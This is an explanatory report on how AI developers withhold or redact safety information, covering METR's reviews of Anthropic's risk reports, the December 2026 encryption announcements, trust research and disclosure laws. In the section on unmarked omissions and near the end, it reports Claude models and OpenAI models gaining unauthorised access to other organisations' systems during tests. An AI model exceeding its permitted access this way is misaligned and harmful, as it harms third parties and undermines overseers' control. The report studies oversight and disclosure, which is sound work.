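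Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has over it. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

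METR's published record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. METR reported that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, that the evidence in one report was inadequate, and that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have left these out. Anthropic also let METR publish the October 2026 review, though it could have vetoed publication.

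METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk every time, and may well have been right to. These reviews can't show what would happen if METR decided that a model was too dangerous, when Anthropic would have much more reason to use its rights or withdraw access. Outsiders also can't detect criticism that METR softened in advance to preserve the relationship. A second reviewer working from the same private text would help. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

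METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies, is the closest thing to a comparison with other developers. Elsewhere, usually nobody tells outsiders whether a redacted passage mattered, and sometimes there is no document at all.

### Late and missing documents

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said it considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. But people outside the company were already using the model, and the risk of misuse doesn't depend on whether a developer calls a release experimental.

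OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model and did not need a separate one. This policy is reasonable if the model can't do anything dangerous that earlier models couldn't, but outsiders would normally look in the system card for evidence of that. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later, in August.

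When a system card comes out at launch, customers can consider the model's risks before they build on it, and researchers know which abilities to test first. If the card comes even a few weeks later, many people have already made those decisions. The developer may also be tempted to treat an uneventful launch as proof that the model is safe.

METR's reviews show how much later evidence can change a verdict. METR would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. When METR reviewed the February report, later evidence persuaded it to accept a conclusion that the report had failed to support. Nobody had that evidence when Anthropic decided to release the model.

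Detailed reviews also take time. Anthropic's policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months, separately from model releases. Each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving it. METR's review of automated research, published on November 5, covered the models as of July 15, 113 days earlier. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier rate, as METR estimated, it made about as much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in seven and a half months.

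A careful review takes time, and a rushed one could do more harm than some delay by giving false assurance. A developer can reduce the harm from delay by publishing a short account of the main risks on release day and the full argument later. Anthropic's policy partly does this by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

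For a model used only inside the company, the equivalent deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic makes that determination, so they can't tell whether an analysis is late.

### Why an unmarked omission is worse than a redaction

A visible redaction at least shows readers that a safety report is incomplete, so they can lower their confidence in it, ask what is missing and look for a reviewer who has read the full text. If material is removed without a mark, readers may assume they have seen all the evidence.

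Suppose a developer runs 12 safety tests and the model fails two. If the developer publishes ten results and marks two as redacted, a cautious reader will assume that the model passed between ten and 12 tests. If the developer leaves the failures out, the model appears to have passed ten out of ten. The reader has the same ten results in both cases, but in the second has no reason to suspect that any are missing.

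In one small example, Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" in its February report, treating the lack of an answer as evidence for its conclusion. METR noticed because it compared the summary with the responses, which most readers could not do.

Standard checklists make some omissions visible. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses the same questions for every company, so a blank answer is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a system card. However, a checklist can reveal only the kinds of omission its designers thought of. It can show that a company publishes a list of incidents, but not that the list is complete.

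On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A follow-up letter from the office of Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could affirm that these were the only such incidents.

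Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access in January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

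The January incident happened before METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March. METR had the unredacted text but could not have found the incident there, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. The four tests cover only what a developer wrote down and then removed. To find what the developer never wrote down, a reviewer needs to be able to ask for the underlying records, and in this case the request alone exposed the gap.

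Readers may learn little from a marked redaction. In the contents list of an earlier risk report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "[Appendix redacted]". The entry starts on the same page as the next appendix, so readers of the public version can't tell how long the original was. A label such as "intellectual property" gives the developer's reason for hiding a passage, but readers also need to know whether the passage would make them more or less worried. A reviewer can often tell them that in a sentence without revealing the secret.

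## What does partial disclosure do to public trust?

When a reviewer reports that a hidden passage matters, readers have to decide whether to believe the reviewer. The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which an audience gives, from trustworthiness, a quality of the person or institution asking to be trusted. She thinks trustworthiness consists of honesty, competence and reliability. More trust isn't always better, since people can trust a fraud. They need evidence that helps them trust only the trustworthy.

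In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill argued that publishing more information doesn't build trust by itself and may only confuse people who can't sort and check it. On this view, disclosure helps an audience that can assess it, so a document that is useful to a cryptographer can be useless to a hospital manager. O'Neill also considered deception a greater threat to trust than secrecy.

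The cryptography announcements of December 2026 are a good test of this idea, because US agencies and AI companies warned the public about a weakness in encryption but told almost nobody what it was.

### A week of announcements

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government about their progress since the summer. The secret held for months, but in late November, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with major implications for encryption. There were also rumours of Anthropic breaking RSA, an old and very common encryption method that probably depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers.

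The official announcements followed within a week:

| Date | Who made it | What they disclosed | What they left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Papers on a theoretical attack against post-quantum encryption | The unreleased models that found it |
| December 2 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A call to replace older encryption faster, with a list of algorithms to look for | Whether any of them had a new weakness |
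| December 2 | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | AI companies had reported discoveries that affect some encryption in use | The algorithms and the companies |
| December 3 | NIST, which sets US civilian encryption standards | Confidence in its post-quantum standards, and a plan to retire older ones sooner | The algorithms and the secret findings |
| December 3 | UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery is new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers | The algorithms, and whether quantum computers are involved |
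| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | The algorithms, methods and exact timelines |

Many people confused Anthropic's published papers with the secret findings. The papers are about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained that larger keys add less security than cryptographers had thought, but only at impractically large sizes. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe" to use the result.

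Anthropic showed the papers to a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them, and stated that they had no practical consequences for current systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the papers still caused alarm and then a backlash from security experts. Publication didn't prevent the confusion, but it let outsiders correct it within days because they could read the mathematics and work out what an attack would require, which they couldn't do for the secret findings.

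In the two US announcements of December 2, the NSA urged the owners of classified systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, while the joint statement described no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, but they seemed contradictory, and the agencies didn't explain how they fit together. Bellovin pointed out that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, and an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later. Replacing encryption also takes years, so it can be urgent to start well before the danger arrives.

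NIST (2026) said it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted that the quoted phrase seems to refer to the published lattice papers. If so, the agency that tells ordinary organisations which encryption to use had given them no assessment of the secret findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up some of this on December 5 by confirming that the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Officials also tried to reassure people that day, with one telling Caputo and colleagues that "the world is not ending."

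### Reports of a pause

By then, newspapers were reporting that the government had asked the companies to stop looking for such weaknesses. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times article of December 3, which reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this.

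The accounts differ on details. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic paused in October, and Google and OpenAI in November. But it also placed the order to halt in the week of the NSA's warning, which doesn't fit those dates. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

If the reports are right, the joint statement of December 5 omitted that the companies had stopped searching for new attacks. In it, the companies described searching for weaknesses as best practice and explained that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so most readers would assume the research was continuing. The statement could still be accurate, because the companies might have kept up routine tests while pausing the search for new attacks. But under O'Neill's distinction, openly refusing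 to discuss the methods is secrecy, whereas describing the value of research without mentioning that it had stopped would come closer to deception.

### Working out the secret from the advice

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda maintains the encryption code of the Go programming language. On the day of the NSA's warning, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the secret discovery probably concerned 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large part of internet traffic. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, worked through similar evidence two days later. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

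1. Cryptographers normally consider a 256-bit curve about as strong as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, and stronger than RSA with 2,048-bit keys.
2. The NSA asked operators to look for algorithms that it does not approve. Its examples include the 256-bit curves but not 2,048-bit RSA, although it does not approve that either.
3. It allows 2,048-bit RSA to stay in some older systems, but makes no such exception for the curves.
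4. The NSA therefore seems more worried about the algorithm that ought to be stronger, which would make sense if someone had found a new weakness in it.

Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA credited AI companies with the discovery and mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

Garrett pointed out a more innocent explanation. The NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so it can leave one out without judging it weak. It may tolerate 2,048-bit RSA only because some old equipment can't use anything else, while equipment that supports the 256-bit curves can usually handle larger ones too. Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA did not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

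Garrett gave more weight to the behaviour of browser makers. Google's Chrome was about to stop trusting some certificates that rely on a 256-bit curve, but would keep trusting the equivalent 2,048-bit RSA certificates. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier had also heard from a reliable source that the most common of these curves was "broken", though Schneier warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They can call an algorithm broken even if the attack is too expensive for anyone to carry out.

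All of this is inference or hearsay, and neither the agencies nor the companies have named an algorithm. VandeHei's sources also say the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

If Valsorda is right, though, the secrecy worked badly. A specialist needed less than a day to identify the likely subject, and a hostile government's specialists could have done the same. The NSA could hardly avoid this, since it can't advise people on what to replace without hinting at what is weak. But most of the people the hints confused were those the agencies wanted to protect.

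### Conflicting advice

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and was among the most alarmed. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes a post in which Prince wrote "it's a big deal" and "we can't give you all the details yet". The advice that people received that week varied a great deal:

| Who gave it | Advice |
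| --- | --- |
| Prince | Assume that anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves is at risk |
| Valsorda | Replace the 256-bit curves quickly; RSA with long keys might do as a stopgap |
| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | People are reading too much into the advisories; this is a strategic priority, not an emergency |
| Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy | Ordinary users should keep their software up to date |
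| The NCSC | Keep to the existing deadlines, which give the most important systems until the end of 2030 |

In *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Shostack (2026) recounts that Prince soon retreated to recommending the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack says are not very clear.

Some of these recommendations are for different people. Someone with a laptop can wait for an update, while an engineer who runs a certificate system has to choose an algorithm. But Prince and Valsorda were both addressing engineers, and they disagreed about RSA. An engineer who followed Prince might spend weeks replacing RSA when the curves were the problem, or reject RSA as a stopgap and have nothing for equipment that can't use post-quantum encryption. Prince knew something Valsorda apparently didn't, so an outsider might reasonably defer to him. But Prince couldn't explain his reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell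 whether his advice reflected secret evidence about RSA or just caution.

Garrett gives an example of a decision that depends on the missing information. Many companies keep the secret keys that identify their computers in a security chip. Most chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA, which is slow, and a 256-bit curve. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from such a chip would cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking the curve costs more than that, a company is probably safer leaving its keys in the chip than switching to stronger keys stored on an ordinary disk, but if it costs much less, the chip offers little protection. Garrett has no idea what breaking the curve costs, and so can't decide where the keys should be kept.

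Defenders need only a rough minimum cost for the attack, not an explanation of how it works, and the companies could perhaps have published that figure without revealing their methods. They might reply that attackers could use it to judge whether the problem was worth pursuing, and that it could soon be out of date. Both objections are reasonable, but defenders also need to judge whether the problem is worth the expense of fixing.

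Investors reacted before anyone could answer such questions. Bitcoin, which depends on a 256-bit elliptic curve, lost more than 20% of its value and Ethereum fell 15%, according to Wheatley. Caputo and colleagues reported that shares in cybersecurity companies soared. These movements don't directly measure trust in the announcements, because some investors may have believed the worst rumours while others sold because they expected everyone else to.

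Soghoian worried most that panic would lead organisations to replace their encryption too fast. He compared this with the Y2K problem, when programmers had years to plan and test fixes for software that couldn't handle the year 2000. A hurried change costs more and can take important systems offline. For many organisations, a badly managed upgrade may be a more immediate danger than the secret attack.

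### What a second informed body adds

On December 3, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He described it as "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice papers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and thought people should not worry about their bank accounts.

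The US agencies had left open whether the NSA's warning was about the lattice papers, and on December 2, Matishak and Martin could not tell. A day later, Whitehouse ruled that out without revealing anything an attacker could use. The US agencies could have said the same in their statements.

The NCSC also has no AI model or shares to sell, so a commercial motive can't explain its confirmation. But it had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and it isn't clear whether its own experts checked the mathematics. If they didn't, its confirmation is weaker evidence.

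Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the discovery is real, and that the NCSC would confirm a real discovery 90% of the time. The other numbers here are made up too:

| How the NCSC reached its view | Chance it would confirm a false discovery | Reader's estimate after the confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It checked the mathematics itself | 5% | 95% |
| It relied mostly on the NSA | 60% | 60% |

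The calculation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) in the first case and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) in the second. A body that only repeats another's opinion adds little, however respected it is. The NCSC could have made its statement more valuable by explaining what its experts had done.

The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so it may share some of the NSA's reasons for secrecy. People who distrust one are likely to distrust the other, and would have found academic cryptographers more persuasive. But Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

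Anthropic and OpenAI reported in their own statement that they had found weaknesses separately. This is another kind of corroboration, because competitors have little reason to vouch for each other's work. But they did not say they had found the same weakness, so each company may be the only source for its own result.

### Arguments over keeping the findings secret

The companies want to give defenders time. The weaknesses are mathematical, so nobody can fix them with a small patch. Organisations have to replace the affected algorithms everywhere, which takes a long time, and until they do, a published method would help attackers. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work. He thought the government's handling looked like "smart, proactive thinking", and wrote that all three companies welcomed the detailed guidance.

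Joyce's call for calm is compatible with this position, and the reassurances from the NCSC and the companies support it. But calm is harder to justify to someone who can't see the evidence. Joyce used to work at the NSA, which makes him well qualified to interpret its advisories and gives sceptics a reason to discount what he says.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement. Her argument is persuasive about research in general, and it is supported by how quickly an outsider matched Google's secret quantum circuits. But it doesn't settle how long a company should withhold a particular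 attack.

The government reportedly wants to go further than a temporary pause. According to Wheatley's account of the Reuters report, the NSA intends to require security clearances for researchers who do this work and to see any code-breaking discoveries first. Experts doubted this was feasible. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The companies also employ people from many countries, some of whom could lose access to their own research.

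Soghoian also objects to who is speaking for the government. He thinks NIST should do it, and that cryptographers should be briefed and free to discuss what they learn. Instead, the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor. Soghoian says outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into other people's.

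The companies' remark that the weaknesses "have always existed" makes this conflict more awkward, because the NSA may already have known about them. Only people with access to classified information can tell whether it did. Schneier's *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016) explains that the agency may keep a flaw secret if it believes nobody else will find it, a policy known as NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Schneier thought such judgements were prone to hubris and optimism. They look even riskier now that two AI companies have separately found weaknesses within a few months.

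### How a missing explanation fed suspicion for decades

An older case shows how long a small omission can damage trust. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that became widely used, including the 256-bit curve in Valsorda's inference. The designers had derived each curve from an arbitrary starting number, or seed. According to Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the NSA supplied the seeds and did not explain how it had chosen them. Cryptographers suspected that the agency had picked seeds that gave it a backdoor. They had good reason, because the NSA did put a backdoor into a random number generator.

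In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic found how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. Valsorda (2026) checked the finding with his own program and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that used the time on a computer's clock in 1997 or 1998 as its starting point. They did not come from English sentences that an NSA mathematician later forgot, as cryptographers' lore had it. The procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not find a good explanation for which ones the designers kept.

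A few lines of documentation in 2000 could have spared cryptographers most of this. They would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker, so there was no obvious security reason to omit them. Valsorda wrote that the discovery reinforced confidence in the curves, because anyone could rerun the procedure and get the same seeds.

Less than two months later, he inferred that one of the same curves was probably much weaker than people had thought. The October discovery is still evidence that the designers were honest, but honest designers can choose mathematics with a flaw that nobody has noticed. This is why O'Neill treats honesty and competence as separate parts of trustworthiness. Evidence about how a developer behaved doesn't show how well its system works.

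### What surveys and experiments have measured

Surveys measure trust more directly than market prices do, although they usually ask about companies in general. In a Pew Research Center report published in April 2025, 59% of 5,410 US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of 1,013 AI experts. The experts knew far more about the technology, so ignorance alone probably doesn't explain the public's distrust. In annual surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

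These surveys can't isolate the effect of partial disclosure. Someone who distrusts AI companies may be thinking of job losses or privacy rather than withheld training methods, and most people have probably never read a system card.

Experiments can isolate the effect of withholding information, at least in simpler settings. *Hiding Personal Information Reveals the Worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) describes seven experiments on people who decline to answer personal questions. Observers judged them less trustworthy, and often preferred people who admitted to something unsavoury. The people who withheld information did not expect this reaction. Observers were harsh only when the person had chosen to withhold it. If people judge AI companies the same way, they may forgive a company that withholds information at a government's request more readily than one that does so for its own reasons.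 Companies would then have an incentive to mention such requests, and to exaggerate them.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested the unravelling argument that silence counts as bad news. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, as the theory predicts. But when the number was hidden, many guessers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high unless they got repeated feedback.

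The two results are compatible, because people can dislike having information withheld and still guess too generously about what it is. A developer that redacts bad news might therefore lose some goodwill and still leave readers too optimistic. In its reviews, METR sometimes tells readers whether a hidden passage was better or worse than the visible evidence, which is similar to the feedback in the experiment. But a reader would have to follow several reviews to learn from it.

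More detail doesn't always increase trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students whose peers graded their coursework before an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but a short explanation of how it worked restored their trust. When they also saw the detailed scores behind the calculation, the benefit disappeared. This fits O'Neill's view that people need information they can use. So a 244-page system card may do less for public trust than a clear summary, though specialists need the full document.

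None of these experiments involved an AI developer, a redacted safety report or an outside reviewer. They also measured trust rather than trustworthiness, so an explanation that raised trust did not necessarily deserve to be believed.

### Is "too dangerous to release" just marketing?

A company that announces its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising it. OpenAI's chief executive made this charge when he called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". The charge was plausible because little of the harm that OpenAI itself had warned about with GPT-2 had occurred.

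Later evidence lets outsiders test several versions of the charge:

| Version of the charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model couldn't do what Anthropic claimed | Three of its five findings in the program curl were false alarms | The AI Security Institute's own tests; outside firms confirmed most of the findings they reviewed |
| Anthropic exaggerated how serious the flaws were | Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws critical or high, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that way | Maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have |
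| The restriction was unnecessary | Anthropic's safety policy did not require it | Most of the flaws were still unpatched |
| Anthropic restricted the model for publicity | It had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone | It spent up to $100 million in credits on helping defenders |

The evidence against the first version is strong, particularly because the AI Security Institute is a government body with no stake in Anthropic's sales. The charge of exaggeration is partly right, because a company that uses its own model's ratings to count "serious" flaws will report more of them than the people who have to fix them would.

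Whether the restriction was necessary is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with the model. A lack of attacks would have made the warning look foolish if Anthropic had released the model, but it proves little when the model was restricted, as with GPT-2. But by June, Anthropic was selling the more advanced Fable 5 to the public. This suggests the company thought safeguards could manage the danger, though it doesn't show that those safeguards would have been ready in April.

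The last version of the charge is about Anthropic's motive. The credits cost Anthropic money, but they also introduced the model to some of the world's largest technology companies, which would have to pay for further use. Anthropic could have intended the credits both to help these companies and to win them as customers.

The marketing charge is weaker for the December findings, although Anthropic and OpenAI both had investors to impress. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed the weaknesses privately. They named themselves only after the US agencies had issued their warning and the Financial Times had reported that the two companies were behind it. A company that mainly wanted publicity would probably have spoken first. Both companies also took on considerable expense by promising to replace their own encryption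 much earlier than planned, and outsiders will be able to see whether they do it.

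## What do laws and proposed standards require a developer to disclose?

In most of the cases so far, the developer decided what to publish. Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosures, mainly about danger. Three US states have laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), but none requires a developer to publish its method. The European Union collects some information about methods but mostly keeps it from the public.

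California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers can sign the European Commission's (2025) code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The table covers the code's safety and security chapter.

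| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Voluntary since 2025; the AI Act's duties enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Signatories with "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
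| What the developer must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to an authority | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | Same as New York | A full report on each model; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
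| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | In public summaries: protecting safeguards and commercial information. In full model reports to the AI Office: national security laws only. In incident reports: other EU laws |
| Must redactions be marked and justified? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Same | Same | No such rule for public summaries |
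| Who may see the full text | No outsider has an automatic right | Same | An independent auditor | The EU's AI Office |

### What the state laws leave hidden

A transparency report need only give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a website and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

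The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer could comply without publishing any exam scores or anything about its training data.

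The redaction rule is nearly identical in all three states. A developer that redacts a passage must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal and keep the full text for five years. But it has to explain the redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer that considers even the subject secret may be able to explain almost nothing. Without this exception, the rule would be a real improvement for readers of safety documents that give no sign of what is missing.

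The rule covers what kind of information is missing and why, which is part of what METR looked at in its four tests. It doesn't require anyone to tell readers whether the missing passage would change their view of the conclusion. It also applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic's risk reports contain far more than the required summaries, so the rule may not cover some of their redactions. Because the laws require summaries, a developer can also leave an awkward detail out of the first draft and have nothing to redact.

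A separate rule covers some of these omissions by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that reported ten passed tests but left out two failed ones could break this rule. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research probably would not break it, because the statement matched the company's best estimate.

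Whether a law applies can depend on how much compute the developer used to train a model, and outsiders can't check this because few developers disclose it. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than that. If Anthropic counts operations the way the laws do, it did not have to publish transparency reports for most of those models, though it published system cards anyway.

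California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

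### Who checks a redaction

California and New York both considered letting outsiders check what developers withhold, but both dropped the idea. An earlier version of California's SB 53, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. It would also have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", whereas the final law requires them to describe their approach.

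*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that included annual audits and let the state's homeland security division and attorney general see unredacted safety protocols. The amended text contains neither provision. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker final terms to pressure from the technology industry, though the sponsors wanted stronger rules.

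Akerman, another law firm, points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework. It loosely compares the Illinois law with securities law, which makes sellers disclose enough for buyers to judge an investment themselves, rather than having the government judge it. Securities law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to have an outside accountant audit their figures, and California and New York have no equivalent requirement for AI developers.

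Illinois restored the audit requirement, and from 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes or copies.

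The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so the auditor could find that a redaction was unnecessary or badly explained. The state laws give no other outsider that job. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and the law, not whether its models are safe, so a developer that fully follows a weak framework could pass.

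The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, which it can redact first. The state also receives a redacted copy. But the auditor must describe its methods and the kinds of information it reviewed, which should help readers judge how much it saw. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

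These audits would address some objections to relying on METR. Anthropic can't legally cancel them if it dislikes a result, though it can presumably choose a different auditor the next year. The ban on financial ties would not stop an auditor from softening criticism to keep a client, and it would not cover friendships between the auditor's staff and the developer's.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared state approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Companies have reason to prefer three similar laws to three different ones, and these laws require little that the largest developers weren't already doing. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough.

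### What Europe asks for

The EU code gives a regulator much more than the state laws do. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it has to send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, a report with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The report includes:

- the results of all tests relevant to the model's main risks, and how the developer ran and scored them
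- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each of those tests
- the safeguards, and their limitations
- a high-level account of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months
- information about any major change in the wider risks, such as a new architecture or training technique that greatly improves what models can do.

The random samples are a good idea because they prevent a developer from picking only the answers that make its model look safe. The last two items come closer than anything else in these rules to requiring a developer to disclose its method. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the model's architecture.

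The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information without saying that they have done so. The AI Act does separately require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

A signatory can delay its full report by up to 15 business days if it sends the AI Office an interim version at once and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Google took about that long, three weeks, to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With an interim version, the regulator would have had the main risk arguments from the start.

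The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report. The same report quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned from "a corporate blog post" that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

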